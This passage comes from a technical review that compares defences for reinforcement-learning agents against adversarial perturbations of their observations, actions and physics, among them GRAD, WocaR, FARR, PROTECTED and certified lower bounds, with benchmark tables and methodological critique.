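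The max-cost attack, which has no coupling, also caused TCRL 3.2 to 4.2 times as much cost as the coupled attack, depending on the task. The agent trained against the max-cost attack did better under it than TCRL did. The coupled attack was also meant to lower reward, but TCRL earned more under it than with no attack, with reward rising from 760 to 900 on Car-Run. Xu and colleagues attribute this to TCRL's cautious strategy, but a poorly optimised attacker would produce the same pattern.

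Removing the worst-case cost constraint raised the cost under the coupled attack from 0.18 to 20.52 on Car-Run and from 1.56 to 27.60 on Ball-Run. Removing the two reward constraints lowered the reward on every task but reduced the cost to zero on two of them. Most of TCRL's protection against coupled attacks therefore seems to come from a cost estimate that doesn't account for coupling.

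## Which defence holds up better in experiments?

In experiments by Liang and colleagues, GRAD kept a higher return than every other defence tested, on all five robots and under every kind of attack. Its lead was large on Humanoid, the simulated human figure, and often small on the others. But GRAD trained for longer than ordinary adversarial training did, and no other research group appears to have repeated the comparison.

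### How the tests worked

The five robots were Hopper, Walker2D, HalfCheetah, Ant and Humanoid, all run in the MuJoCo physics simulator. Liang and colleagues trained ten agents for each method on each robot and reported the median agent's average return over 100 episodes against attackers trained specifically to defeat it. Every method used PPO and an LSTM, so no agent did worse merely because it lacked memory.

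GRAD's agents trained only against temporally-coupled attackers, usually with the limit on how much the attack can change between steps, ε̄, set to one fifth of the budget ε. One main baseline was ATLA, which trains a single agent and a single attacker in turns. Some ATLA agents trained on standard attacks and others on coupled ones. Only those trained on coupled attacks can help separate the effect of the game from that of the training data, because they faced the same kind of attack as GRAD's agents. The other main baseline, WocaR, trains without an attacker and estimates the worst case over every attack the budget allows.

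The scores below for state, action and combined attacks come from the first version of *Game-Theoretic Robust Reinforcement Learning Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations* (2023), which lists its scores in tables. The final version, published at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2024, shows most of them as charts and changes some of the attackers and baselines.

### State attacks

| Test | Training method | Hopper | Walker2D | HalfCheetah | Ant | Humanoid |
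|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | PA-ATLA | 3,425 | 4,153 | 6,175 | 5,340 | 5,792 |
| No attack | PA-ATLA, coupled | 3,476 | 4,032 | 6,291 | 5,431 | 5,659 |
| No attack | WocaR | 3,588 | 4,102 | 6,032 | 5,576 | 5,781 |
| No attack | GRAD | 3,345 | 4,089 | 6,149 | 5,376 | 5,772 |
| Standard attack | PA-ATLA | 2,532 | 2,241 | 3,849 | 2,874 | 1,435 |
| Standard attack | WocaR | 2,570 | 2,715 | 4,225 | 3,145 | 2,236 |
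| Standard attack | GRAD | 2,899 | 3,108 | 4,447 | 3,397 | 2,787 |
| Coupled attack | PA-ATLA, coupled | 2,286 | 2,095 | 3,572 | 2,594 | 1,462 |
| Coupled attack | WocaR | 2,298 | 2,562 | 4,136 | 3,046 | 1,974 |
| Coupled attack | GRAD | 2,867 | 2,945 | 4,526 | 3,519 | 2,864 |

Under coupled attacks, GRAD's lead over WocaR ranges from 9% on HalfCheetah to 45% on Humanoid, and averages 22%. Liang and colleagues report an average lead of 45% over the strongest baseline in the final version of their paper, but the first version gave 45% as the largest lead. GRAD's average lead over the PA-ATLA agents trained on coupled attacks is also 45%, but WocaR is the stronger baseline because it outscored those agents on every robot, though only narrowly on Hopper. Unless the scores changed between versions, 22% is the better summary of GRAD's lead over the strongest baseline.

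GRAD scored 13% more than WocaR on average under standard attacks, even though it had not trained against standard attackers, whose false readings can jump from one step to the next. That figure probably understates the gap. Every coupled attack is also a standard one, yet the coupled attackers hurt WocaR more on all five robots, so the standard attackers must have missed stronger attacks. If we measure an agent's robustness to standard attacks by the lower of its scores under the two kinds of attack, GRAD's average lead is 20%.

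Coupled training data alone doesn't seem to explain GRAD's success. PA-ATLA trained on the same kind of data but did worse than WocaR, which trained without an attacker.

GRAD's robustness reduced its return only slightly when there was no attack. On Hopper, its natural return was the lowest of the four and 7% below WocaR's, but on the other robots it was within 4% of the best. None of the defences makes an agent safe, though. On Humanoid, the standard attack cut GRAD's return by more than half. Images in the paper show the WocaR agent tending to topple to one side under a coupled attack, while the GRAD agent stays more stable.

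Liang and colleagues also varied the coupling limit. They trained state attackers with ε̄ between 0.01 and 0.1 and found that WocaR did worst at 0.02. At looser limits, WocaR's return rose, while GRAD's stayed roughly level. They take this as a sign that coupling exposes a weakness in earlier defences. But a looser limit allows every attack that a tighter one does, so an agent's true worst-case return cannot rise with ε̄. The rise in WocaR's return shows that training found weaker attacks when more were allowed. The gap between the two defences was widest at 0.02, which is also the fairest limit for comparing them because the attackers did WocaR the most harm there.

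Changing the limit used in GRAD's training from one fifth to one tenth of ε altered the trained agents' performance by no more than 5%. GRAD also kept its lead on Hopper and Humanoid when Liang and colleagues varied the attack budget.

### Action attacks

For action attacks, the budget was 0.15 on Ant and Humanoid and 0.2 on the other robots. The table includes AR-PPO, a PPO version of Tessler and colleagues' method for action attacks.

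| Test | Training method | Hopper | Walker2D | HalfCheetah | Ant | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard attack | ATLA | 2,872 | 3,108 | 3,994 | 2,752 | 3,120 |
| Standard attack | AR-PPO | 1,235 | 1,305 | 1,523 | 1,120 | 1,117 |
| Standard attack | WocaR | 2,943 | 3,269 | 3,840 | 3,345 | 3,419 |
| Standard attack | GRAD | 3,039 | 3,298 | 4,016 | 3,569 | 4,106 |
| Coupled attack | ATLA, coupled | 2,625 | 2,780 | 3,815 | 3,382 | 3,092 |
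| Coupled attack | AR-PPO | 974 | 1,120 | 1,439 | 679 | 585 |
| Coupled attack | WocaR | 2,673 | 2,860 | 4,018 | 3,260 | 3,132 |
| Coupled attack | GRAD | 3,125 | 3,179 | 4,320 | 3,619 | 4,156 |

Under standard attacks, GRAD was less than 1% ahead of the best baseline on Walker2D and HalfCheetah, which is within the margin of error. The lead was 3% on Hopper, 7% on Ant and 20% on Humanoid. Under coupled attacks, the lead ranged from 7% to 33% and averaged 15%, although the text of the first version gives an average of over 20%.

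AR-PPO did badly throughout. Liang and colleagues say it handles only random noise. WocaR did much better, although its designers built it to resist false readings.

The final version reports that GRAD leads on Humanoid by 17% under standard attacks and 40% under coupled ones. It compares GRAD with WocaR and agents trained in Tessler and colleagues' two models, the PR-MDP and the NR-MDP. The first version is more useful for judging what the game adds, because it includes ATLA agents trained on coupled action attacks. GRAD beat those agents by 7% on Ant, 34% on Humanoid and 18% on average.

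In another test, random noise replaced the agent's action with probability α, for values of α up to 0.2. At α = 0.2, a walker loses control of its motors for about 200 steps in a full episode. GRAD did better than the action-robust baselines across the range, although it had not trained for this kind of disturbance. Random replacement is a milder test than the PR-MDP, where an adversary picks the replacement, so the result is better evidence that GRAD can handle unreliable motors than that it can handle attackers.

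### Attacks on readings and actions together

The first version also tests an attacker that decides at each step whether to falsify the reading or alter the action.

| Test | Training method | Hopper | Walker2D | HalfCheetah | Ant | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard attack | ATLA | 2,294 | 2,503 | 4,028 | 2,750 | 1,981 |
| Standard attack | WocaR | 2,469 | 2,594 | 4,012 | 3,024 | 2,263 |
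| Standard attack | GRAD | 2,846 | 2,897 | 4,168 | 3,286 | 3,042 |
| Coupled attack | ATLA, coupled | 1,994 | 2,492 | 3,694 | 3,145 | 1,972 |
| Coupled attack | WocaR | 2,297 | 2,497 | 3,935 | 2,887 | 2,180 |
| Coupled attack | GRAD | 3,051 | 2,932 | 4,096 | 3,336 | 3,295 |

Under coupled attacks, GRAD again led in every environment, beating the best baseline by 51% on Humanoid and 33% on Hopper, but by only 6% on Ant and 4% on HalfCheetah. Liang and colleagues give the smallest improvement as 10%, which doesn't match this table. They repeat the figure for the final version of the experiment, where the attacker alters both the reading and the action at every step, and it may be correct there.

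The scores also suggest that this attacker was not very well trained. An attacker that can choose its target can always choose to falsify the readings, so with the same budget it should do at least as much damage as one that can only falsify readings. But on Humanoid, WocaR's return was 2,180 against the coupled attacker that could choose and 1,974 against the coupled state attacker.

### Altered physics and a longer memory

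Liang and colleagues also changed one physical property of three robots after training. They compared GRAD with two versions of robust natural actor-critic (RNAC), a 2023 method for agents trained in a simulator that doesn't match the real world. The two versions differ in how they model the mismatch.

| Robot and condition | RNAC, double sampling | RNAC, inaccurate models | GRAD |
|---|---|---|---|
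| Hopper, unchanged | 3,502 | 3,254 | 3,482 |
| Hopper, stiffer leg joint | 2,359 | 2,289 | 2,692 |
| Walker2D, unchanged | 4,322 | 4,248 | 4,359 |
| Walker2D, stiffer foot joint | 4,078 | 4,129 | 4,204 |
| HalfCheetah, unchanged | 5,524 | 5,569 | 6,047 |
| HalfCheetah, limited back actuators | 768 | 1,143 | 1,369 |

GRAD scored highest after each change, but the table gives only one altered setting per robot. On Walker2D, it led the better version of RNAC by 75 points, but the standard deviation of its own score was 132. On HalfCheetah, GRAD lost 77% of its return and the better version of RNAC lost 79%, so neither method was robust to the change.

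Another test gave the state attacker a longer memory by applying the coupling limit to the average perturbation over the last ten steps instead of only the last perturbation.

| Training method | Hopper | Walker2D | HalfCheetah | Ant | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PA-ATLA | 2,334 | 2,137 | 3,669 | 2,689 | 1,573 |
| WocaR | 2,256 | 2,619 | 4,228 | 3,229 | 2,017 |
| GRAD | 2,869 | 3,134 | 4,439 | 3,617 | 2,736 |

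GRAD's lead over the better baseline averages 19%. The paper's short description leaves unclear how the limit on the attack worked, and the kind of attack depends on that. If each new perturbation had to stay within ε̄ of the ten-step average, and ε̄ was one fifth of ε, reversing a full-strength perturbation would take about 52 steps instead of ten. If the average could move by at most ε̄ per step, the limit would rule out nothing and this would be a standard attack, because replacing one of ten perturbations moves the average by at most a tenth of 2ε, which is exactly ε̄.

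### How fair was the comparison?

GRAD trained for 20 million steps on Ant and Humanoid and 10 million on the other three robots, while the ATLA agents trained for 2 million or 10 million, depending on the difficulty of the task. If Ant and Humanoid were also the difficult tasks for ATLA, GRAD had twice as many training steps on those two and five times as many on the other three.

The difference matters because Liang and colleagues attribute ATLA's weakness partly to giving each player too few iterations per round to find a best response. Training for more steps might fix that without a population, or it might not help at all, as in the wind game.

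Either method could do better when both are given the same number of training steps. GRAD divides its steps among all the policies in its populations. Suppose it runs six rounds and trains two policies in each. A total of 10 million steps gives each policy about 830,000, but a total of 2 million gives each only 167,000, or 167 full-length walks. With so little training, GRAD could easily do worse than ATLA, which uses all its steps to train two networks. A fair test would measure the robust return of both methods at several step totals and find where, if anywhere, the better method changes.

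Results from another paper only hint that GRAD holds up better than ATLA. The ATLA agents in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* trained for 10 million steps on Walker2D and 20 million on Ant, the same as GRAD. Their worst scores were 2,359 on Walker2D and 2,408 on Ant, while GRAD's worst scores under state attack were 2,945 and 3,397. But those ATLA agents faced a wider range of attacks, including the SAC attackers that had exposed weaknesses in a PPO walker. GRAD's attackers used PPO, and an agent that also learned with PPO may look safer against them than it is.

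Even with equal budgets, comparing GRAD with ATLA would not show which part of GRAD does the work. Several things change at once:

| | ATLA trained on coupled attacks | GRAD |
|---|---|---|
| Opponents in training | The latest one | A mixture of stored ones |
| Weights on the opponents | None needed | Meta-Nash equilibrium |
| Training per round | Short | Long enough to approach a best response |
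| Finished agent | One policy | A mixture of policies |

The ablations in the GRAD paper vary ε and ε̄, but none separates the effect of the meta-Nash weights from that of the larger population. Rerunning GRAD with equal weights on all the stored opponents and everything else unchanged would do this. If that agent did as well, the benefit would come from variety among the opponents, and solving the meta-game would be unnecessary. The result is hard to predict, because Vinitsky and colleagues improved Hopper's robustness with three equally weighted adversaries, while Dong and colleagues did better by concentrating on the worst few.

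A second useful experiment would attack each policy in the finished mixture separately, because some of GRAD's robust return may come from the attacker's uncertainty about which policy it faces. If one policy alone were as robust as the mixture, users could deploy it and would not need to keep secret which policy had been drawn.

The published margins of error show how much one agent's score varied over 100 episodes, but not how much the ten training runs differed from each other, so a lead of 4% or 5% on HalfCheetah could be luck. GRAD's 45% lead on Humanoid is harder to explain as luck, particularly as its lead there was large under all three kinds of attack.

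### Has anyone else tested GRAD?

Later comparisons have generally used older baselines. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) introduces the defence BARPO and tests it on Hopper, Walker2D, HalfCheetah and Ant, reporting the median of 17 runs. It compares BARPO with WocaR and two methods that smooth the policy, SA-PPO and RADIAL-PPO. All three are from 2022 or earlier, and none trains an adversary. The nine methods in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* do not include GRAD either.

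Xu and colleagues designed TCRL for temporally-coupled attacks, so their experiments would have been an obvious place to compare it with GRAD. But they did not use GRAD as a baseline, and the version of the paper they presented at the AAMAS conference in 2026 does not cite it. The comparison would have needed some adaptation, because TCRL has to limit a safety cost as well as earn reward.

In *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) group GRAD with PROTECTED, another game-theoretic defence. They say that such methods may produce more robust policies but require a lot of computation and do not scale to image inputs. Their attack, SHIFT, targets agents that see images, and they report that it breaks all known defences and cuts the reward by more than half in various environments. This does not test GRAD, which has no version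 for images, though Liang and colleagues list one as future work.

SHIFT does show what a defence of GRAD's kind leaves out. In a driving simulator, an ordinary attack that can change each pixel by up to 15/255 covers the image in visible noise, but the pedestrians at a crossing stay where they are. SHIFT removes the pedestrians. It uses a diffusion model, trained on images from the environment without an attack, to generate a believable next image from the recent ones. Two signals steer the model as it refines the image:

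- The agent's own policy and value estimates push it towards an image that makes the agent choose a bad action for the true state.
- A second network, trained to recognise ordinary images, pushes it away from anything that looks unnatural.

Both versions of SHIFT keep the agent driving. One follows the real history but changes a detail, such as the pedestrians, and the other shows the agent an imaginary history in which the car has already passed the crossing.

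GRAD's training does not cover such an attack because its adversary must stay within ε of the true state. Sun and colleagues also point out that GRAD's coupling links only two consecutive time steps. The coupling makes the perturbation change slowly, but it doesn't require the false readings to be consistent with each other. A coupled attacker could report that the walker's knee is bending while the knee's angle stays the same, and an agent with a memory might notice. SHIFT is designed to produce observations that could have followed from the previous ones.

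### What a certified lower bound adds

Testing an agent against trained attackers cannot rule out a more damaging attack. A certificate gives a lower bound on the agent's return under any attack within a stated budget. In *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, Li, Panda and Xiang (2026) compute such bounds without training an attacker.

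The method begins by adding random Gaussian noise, with standard deviation σ, to everything the agent observes. An adversary that shifts a reading then only shifts the centre of a cloud of possible readings. If the shift is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, and the agent would usually have seen much the same thing without the attack. For a total shift of at most ε, the probability of any outcome changes by at most

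$$2\Phi\Big(\frac{\varepsilon}{2\sigma}\Big)-1,$$

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

Suppose returns run from 0 to 1, and the noisy agent averages 0.90 without an attack. With σ = 0.05 and a budget of 0.02, the formula limits the drop to 0.16, so an attack can't lower the average below 0.74. If the 0.90 was estimated from 10,000 episodes, allowing for sampling error with 99% confidence subtracts another 0.016, which lowers the guarantee to about 0.73. If the best trained attacker reduces the same agent's average to 0.80, the agent's true worst case lies between 0.73 and 0.80. The guarantee weakens quickly as the budget grows, falling to about 0.2 at a budget of 0.1 and disappearing at 0.2.

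Li and colleagues use a more elaborate calculation that can also penalise variable returns. They tested it on a lunar lander, CartPole and a machine that wears out. Agents trained to avoid risk generally had higher certified returns than agents trained to maximise the average return, especially with large budgets. However, making agents too cautious lowered their certified returns.

The machine repair example shows why caution helps. A repair costs 2 before the machine reaches its worst condition and 5 after that. A cautious agent repairs early, so a false report of the machine's condition is less likely to change its decision, but an agent that is too cautious repairs far too often.

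The calculation doesn't require a single network, so it could in principle certify a mixture like GRAD's, with a network drawn afresh for each episode. But the certificate would apply only to the version of the agent that adds noise to its own readings, and that version may walk less well. The calculation also assumes that the adversary attacks only at the first step. Li and colleagues justify this by noting that an early false reading affects everything that follows, and earlier work on Gaussian noise had shown that an adversary's whole budget can be moved to the first step.

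A bigger obstacle is that the budget covers the entire episode, while GRAD's adversary gets a new one at every step. An adversary that shifts all 17 of the walker's readings by 0.05 for 1,000 steps uses a total Euclidean distance of about 6.5. On the lunar lander, Li and colleagues considered totals below 1. Certifying anything useful at 6.5 would require a σ of about the same size, and that much noise would drown out the walker's readings.

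## What if the agent is trained for the wrong adversary?

An equilibrium strategy guarantees a return only against the adversaries that its game allows. Someone has to set those limits before training, and real conditions may be harsher or milder. GRAD's game, for example, leaves out SHIFT, an attack that removes pedestrians from a driver's view. But an agent that prepares for an adversary stronger than any it will meet can become so cautious that it barely does its job.

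### Conditions that no policy can handle

*Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (Yu et al., 2026) describes a car that learns to drive in all weathers. An adversary that can choose an extreme snowstorm and a high starting speed can make a skid unavoidable. Every policy then has the same worst case, so maximising worst-case performance gives no reason to prefer one policy to another.

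Lanier, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments*, propose a remedy called FARR. Their adversary picks a condition θ, such as the strength of the wind or the position of an object, and the condition holds for the whole episode. The designer picks a return λ. A condition is feasible if a policy trained for that condition alone could earn at least λ. An adversary that picks an infeasible condition pays a large penalty C, so the agent's payoff in the game becomes

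$$U_\lambda(\pi,\theta)=\begin{cases}C & \text{if }\ \max_{\pi'}J(\pi',\theta)<\lambda\\ J(\pi,\theta) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Lanier and colleagues give a small example of a robot that fetches a bowl. The adversary hides the bowl in the left cabinet, the middle one (harder to reach) or the right one (locked). The robot doesn't know where the bowl is and must decide whether to try. They set λ = 1 and C = 500. The other payoffs below are invented for illustration.

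| | Left | Middle | Right (locked) | Right, with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Try to fetch the bowl** | 10 | 5 | −5 | 500 |
| **Do nothing** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 500 |

Without the penalty, the robot risks −5 by trying and guarantees itself 0 by doing nothing, so it does nothing at every equilibrium. FARR counts the locked cabinet as infeasible because the best possible return with the bowl there is 0, which is below λ. With the penalty, the adversary loses 500 if it chooses the locked cabinet, whatever the robot does, so it uses the middle cabinet, and the robot always tries and gets 5. This is the right behaviour if nobody in the real kitchen keeps the bowl in a locked cabinet.

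Lanier and colleagues prove that if the penalty C is larger than any return the agent could earn, and at least one condition is feasible, the adversary always does better with a feasible condition than with an infeasible one. Infeasible conditions therefore never appear in an equilibrium, and nobody has to list them in advance.

The designer still has to choose λ. In the bowl game, λ = 6 would rule out the middle cabinet as well, and λ = 0 would allow the locked one again. Lanier and colleagues suggest setting λ to the lowest average return that an ideal agent would earn in any condition it is likely to meet. The agent may earn less than λ, because the feasibility test uses a policy trained for one known condition, while the agent must handle all of them without being told which it faces.

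### Testing FARR

Lanier and colleagues solved the FARR game with a version of PSRO in which the adversary doesn't learn. Instead, each round adds three randomly chosen conditions to the adversary's population. For each new condition, the program trains a separate policy to estimate the best possible return. On HalfCheetah, each training run took 7 million steps, so a round took 28 million, with one run for the new agent policy and three for the estimates. That is nearly three times as many steps as GRAD used in total on that robot.

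Random search is adequate when there are few conditions to try. The first test, Lava World, has only 24, so eight rounds can cover them all. With dozens of adjustable quantities, random picks would seldom find the hardest feasible combinations, which Lanier and colleagues name as the method's main limitation.

Lava World is a 5 × 5 grid with a small platform surrounded by lava. The adversary places a goal that the agent can't see. The agent loses 1 point for each step before it reaches the goal, for up to 20 steps. If it steps into lava, it loses 15 points and the episode ends. The adversary may put the goal in the lava, where even an ideal agent scores about −15, so those goals are infeasible with λ = −10.

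Lanier and colleagues compared FARR with ordinary worst-case training ("minimax"), a regret objective and domain randomisation. PSRO solved the first two games as well, so differences between them and FARR come from the objective rather than the solver. Domain randomisation trained a single policy on all conditions equally. They scored each agent by its worst return over the feasible goals:

- The minimax adversary always put the goal in the lava, and the agent learned to jump in at once instead of wasting steps on a search.
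- Domain randomisation produced the same behaviour, because most of the 24 goals are in the lava.
- The regret adversary, which *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020) introduced, looks for conditions where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return. It mostly chose goals on the platform, but not the mixture that is hardest for the agent, so the agent's worst case still fell short of FARR's.

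FARR had the best worst-case return. A version without populations, in which the agent and the adversary trained continuously against each other, did much worse. Its worst-case return never rose above −9, and the policies cycled. Good play in Lava World requires the adversary to vary the hiding place, but the networks made nearly fixed choices at most points in training. This result supports storing a population, although the two versions also used different learning algorithms.

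The other tests used HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2D. The adversary chose two numbers that define a probability distribution, and at every step the simulator used that distribution to draw a new horizontal push on the torso. Some choices produce mostly gentle pushes in both directions, and others produce an almost constant push at full force. To find out which choices were feasible, Lanier and colleagues trained seven policies on each robot for each of 121 combinations of the two numbers. They then tried three values of λ per robot.

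FARR did well in all nine tests, and minimax training failed in all of them because its adversary always chose conditions that the robot could not withstand. Domain randomisation and the regret objective did well at some thresholds, such as λ = 600 on Hopper, but at others they left the robot vulnerable to at least one feasible condition. Minimax training also used PSRO, so a good solver evidently can't make up for a badly specified game. A good solver may even make matters worse by finding the impossible conditions more reliably.

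### Adjusting the difficulty during training

Feasibility-guided exploration (FGE), a method from So and colleagues, avoids the threshold λ in tasks where the agent only has to stay safe. In a simulator without randomness, one safe run proves that a condition is feasible, but a crash doesn't prove that it is infeasible, because a better policy might have survived. FGE trains a classifier on this one-sided evidence. It then splits training between the original range of conditions, conditions that no policy has yet survived, and conditions that an earlier policy survived but the current one handles badly.

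On a version of Hopper with a small gap between two platforms, FGE eventually spent a third of its training on the gap, and the robot learned to cross it. Over all tasks, FGE made at least 50% more of the difficult conditions safe than the best earlier method. FARR was among the methods tested, but the comparison varied only how each method chose training conditions, so it is a weak test of FARR's use of PSRO. FGE also stores its past worst cases and trains on them with equal weights, much as fictitious play does. Training became unstable when So and colleagues removed this store. They have no proof that FGE converges, and the classifier relies on there being no randomness.

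FARR treats a condition as either allowed or forbidden for a whole episode. Schott and colleagues adjust the strength of the attack from one moment to the next. At each state s and action a, the attack must leave a fraction α of what is at stake within reach of an agent that has adapted to it:

$$Q_{\text{attacked}}(s,a)\;\ge\;Q_{\text{worst}}(s,a)+\alpha\big[Q_{\text{no attack}}(s,a)-Q_{\text{worst}}(s,a)\big].$$

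Suppose an agent's expected return is 100 without an attack. The strongest attack would reduce this to 80 on open ground and to 0 on a narrow bridge. With α = 0.6, an attack must leave an expected return of at least 92 on open ground and 60 on the bridge. A large perturbation may stay within the limit on open ground, but only a small one will on the bridge. In practice, a critic estimates these values using a copy of the agent that lags slightly behind the original.

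Schott and colleagues tested this on HalfCheetah with false readings. Agents trained at a single attack strength were robust near that strength but not against much weaker or much stronger attacks. Training with random strengths gave broader protection, and the adaptive method with α = 0.6 did better still, both under attack and without one. The ranking is tentative because the tests used one robot and three training runs per setting. Most of the defences described so far may have the same weakness as fixed-strength training, since they train towards one final budget. For instance, the cautious Q-learning of Venkatesh and colleagues assumes that the agent knows ε or an upper bound on it while learning.

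### When the attack is weak or never comes

In the wind game, the equilibrium robot braces and earns 7 in any wind. If the wind always blows from the north once the robot is in use, leaning north would earn 10, so the robot loses 3 points per episode by bracing. It could discover this from its returns, but it doesn't use them because its strategy is fixed.

Liu and colleagues designed a defence called PROTECTED that adapts during use. Training produces a small set of policies, each suited to different attacks. The program then draws one policy per episode and gradually shifts probability towards those that have earned more reward. The networks don't change, so adapting takes hardly any computation.

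The program shifts probability between policies using EXP3, a standard algorithm for choosing among slot machines whose payouts an opponent may control. If the program draws policy π with probability ω(π) and earns a return R, EXP3 adds R/ω(π) to that policy's credit and nothing to the others'. Each policy's next probability is proportional to exp(η × its total credit), where η sets the speed of learning. Suppose the robot can lean north, lean south or brace, each with probability 1/3, and it draws "brace" and earns 0.7 of the maximum return. Bracing gets a credit of 2.1, and with η = 0.1 its probability rises to 38%. Dividing by ω(π) compensates for the program trying some policies less often than others.

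Liu and colleagues measure success by regret, which here means the return that the best single policy would have earned against the attacks that actually occurred, minus what the agent earned. For K policies and T episodes, the expected regret per episode is at most

$$2H\sqrt{\frac{K\ln K}{T}}+\text{gap},$$

where H is the largest possible return of an episode. The gap is the most that a policy outside the set could gain over the best one inside it, under any attack strategy. With five policies and 1,000 episodes, the first term is about 0.18H. Reducing it to 0.05H takes about 13,000 episodes.

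For the wind game's three policies, the gap is zero, and the bound over 1,000 episodes is 1.15 points per episode. If the wind never changes, the adaptive robot averages at least 8.85, compared with 7 for bracing. If the wind changes in the worst possible way, the robot still averages at least 5.85, because bracing is one of the three policies and would have earned 7. Adapting can lower the robot's average score against a determined adversary, but the loss shrinks over more episodes.

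### Which policies to keep

A larger set of policies leaves a smaller gap but takes longer to search, so Liu and colleagues keep only non-dominated policies. A policy is dominated if some mixture of the other stored policies does at least as well against every adversary, in which case storing it adds nothing. Bracing is worth keeping because no mixture of the two leans earns 7 in both winds. If bracing earned only 4.9, an even mixture of the leans would dominate it.

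Each new policy should have the largest possible gain, under some attack, over the best mixture of stored policies. After "lean north", this rule adds "lean south", which gains 10 in a south wind. It then adds bracing, which gains 2 when the two winds are equally likely, and stops. For simulated robots, PROTECTED approximates the rule by training a policy and an attacker together. The attacker is trained to find attacks that the new policy handles better than the stored policies do, whereas GRAD's adversary is always trained to lower the agent's return.

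Liu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee low regret within a reasonable number of episodes if the agent is compared with every possible policy instead of a small set. Their example works like a combination lock. At each of H steps, one of two actions is right, and a single mistake forfeits the reward at the end. The adversary shows the agent the same meaningless reading throughout, so the agent has to find the right sequence by trial and error among 2^H possibilities, about a million for 20 steps. The result may not apply to attacks with a small budget.

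Even a good finite set of policies can be enormous. In another example, the adversary either tells the truth or swaps two states at each step, and any set with fewer than 2^H policies leaves a gap of at least 1/4. However, the return in that example can reach H, so for an episode of 100 steps, a gap of 1/4 is only 0.25% of the maximum. The result therefore rules out a small set that leaves no gap, but a small set could still be useful.

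### How PROTECTED performed

Liu and colleagues used five policies per robot and tested them with false readings. The table compares PROTECTED with WocaR, the best of the three older defences in their tests. The attacked return is the lowest average return across four kinds of attack, two of which use trained attackers.

| Robot | WocaR, no attack | PROTECTED, no attack | WocaR, attacked | PROTECTED, attacked |
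|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,616 | 3,652 | 2,390 | 2,526 |
| Walker2D | 4,156 | 6,319 | 2,722 | 5,803 |
| HalfCheetah | 6,032 | 7,095 | 4,269 | 4,411 |
| Ant | 5,596 | 5,769 | 3,164 | 4,312 |

PROTECTED was designed to raise natural returns, and it does, although the gain is large only on Walker2D and HalfCheetah. (GRAD's natural return was close to WocaR's in GRAD's own tests, so comparing the two could not show how much natural return an agent loses by being cautious.) PROTECTED's higher returns under attack are more surprising, since it doesn't train for the worst case. Its leads under attack on Hopper and HalfCheetah are smaller than the variation between episodes, but those on Ant and Walker2D are substantial.

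Liu and colleagues suspect that the older methods often get stuck in a poor solution, while PROTECTED has to keep finding policies that behave differently. Their evidence is that the best of 21 WocaR agents roughly matched the best PROTECTED agent on every robot except Walker2D, although the median WocaR agent did worse. In the table of these results, WocaR's best score on Walker2D, 4,239, also appears as PROTECTED's median, which should be 5,803. This looks like a copying error, and the same thing happens on Ant, where the difference is small.

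The set of policies matters more than the reweighting. When Liu and colleagues applied EXP3 to a set of three older defences, the combination scored 3,158 on Walker2D and 3,246 on Ant under the strongest attack, far below PROTECTED. PROTECTED already beat the older defences with three policies, and it did better with seven than with five. It took about twice as long to train as WocaR.

Adapting also takes time. The program needed up to 800 episodes to settle on the best policy, or nearly two hours of simulated walking if the walker never falls. A real robot under attack would fall many times while adapting. It would also need a trustworthy measure of its own return, and an adversary that falsifies its speed readings could corrupt that measure too.

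In further tests on Ant, the attack switched on and off, either at regular intervals or at random. PROTECTED still had a higher average return than the older defences, and its probabilities visibly moved after each switch. None of these attackers chose when to switch by watching the agent. The regret bound also covers attackers that do, but it compares the agent only with a fixed policy facing the same attacks, and the attacker might have behaved differently if the agent had used that policy from the start.

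### Minimising the loss that an attack causes

*Regret-based Defense in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Belaire, Varakantham and colleagues, 2024) also minimises regret, but defines it as the gap between a policy's return without an attack and the same policy's return under one. An agent that earns 5,000 normally and 3,500 under attack has a regret of 1,500. One that earns 3,000 and 2,900 has a regret of only 100, although it does worse in both cases. An agent that never moves may have no regret. Belaire and colleagues acknowledge that minimising regret can make an agent too conservative, so one of their methods weighs regret against the ordinary return.

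Computing this regret exactly would require a search over all adversaries. The approximation takes the reward for the chosen action if the reading is true, subtracts the lowest reward for that action in any state close to the reading, and adds up these differences across steps. It requires no attacker, and it teaches a car to leave more room around other vehicles in case its distance readings are wrong. But it counts only immediate rewards. A walker that misjudges its lean may earn its normal reward for many steps before it falls, and the approximation would largely miss this danger.

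The paper builds three defences on this idea. RAD-DRN adapts Q-learning and RAD-PPO adapts PPO. RAD-CHT trains the agent and the adversary in levels, each against a mixture of the opponent's lower levels, so it resembles PSRO with preset weights instead of equilibrium ones. At level 3, for example, the agent meets adversaries from levels 0, 1 and 2 with probabilities of 20%, 40% and 40%. On a simulated motorway, the average scores were:

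| Method | No attack | Trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, no defence | 24.9 | 3.7 |
| RADIAL | 28.6 | 2.4 |
| WocaR | 21.5 | 6.2 |
| RAD-DRN | 24.9 | 22.7 |
| RAD-PPO | 21.0 | 20.6 |
| RAD-CHT | 21.8 | 21.1 |

Another attack on the same task shows how this aim differs from smoothing a policy. The attack changed the action of RADIAL, a smoothing method, in only 5% of attempts, yet RADIAL's score fell to about 4. It changed RAD-CHT's action in 60% of attempts, but the score stayed at 20 because the car had avoided situations where one wrong action leads to a crash.

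The results on simulated robots are less convincing. RAD-PPO and RAD-CHT generally had the highest returns under attack, but they were tested only against gradient searches, not a trained attacker. Gradient searches can miss serious weaknesses, as they did with Zhang and colleagues' PPO walker.

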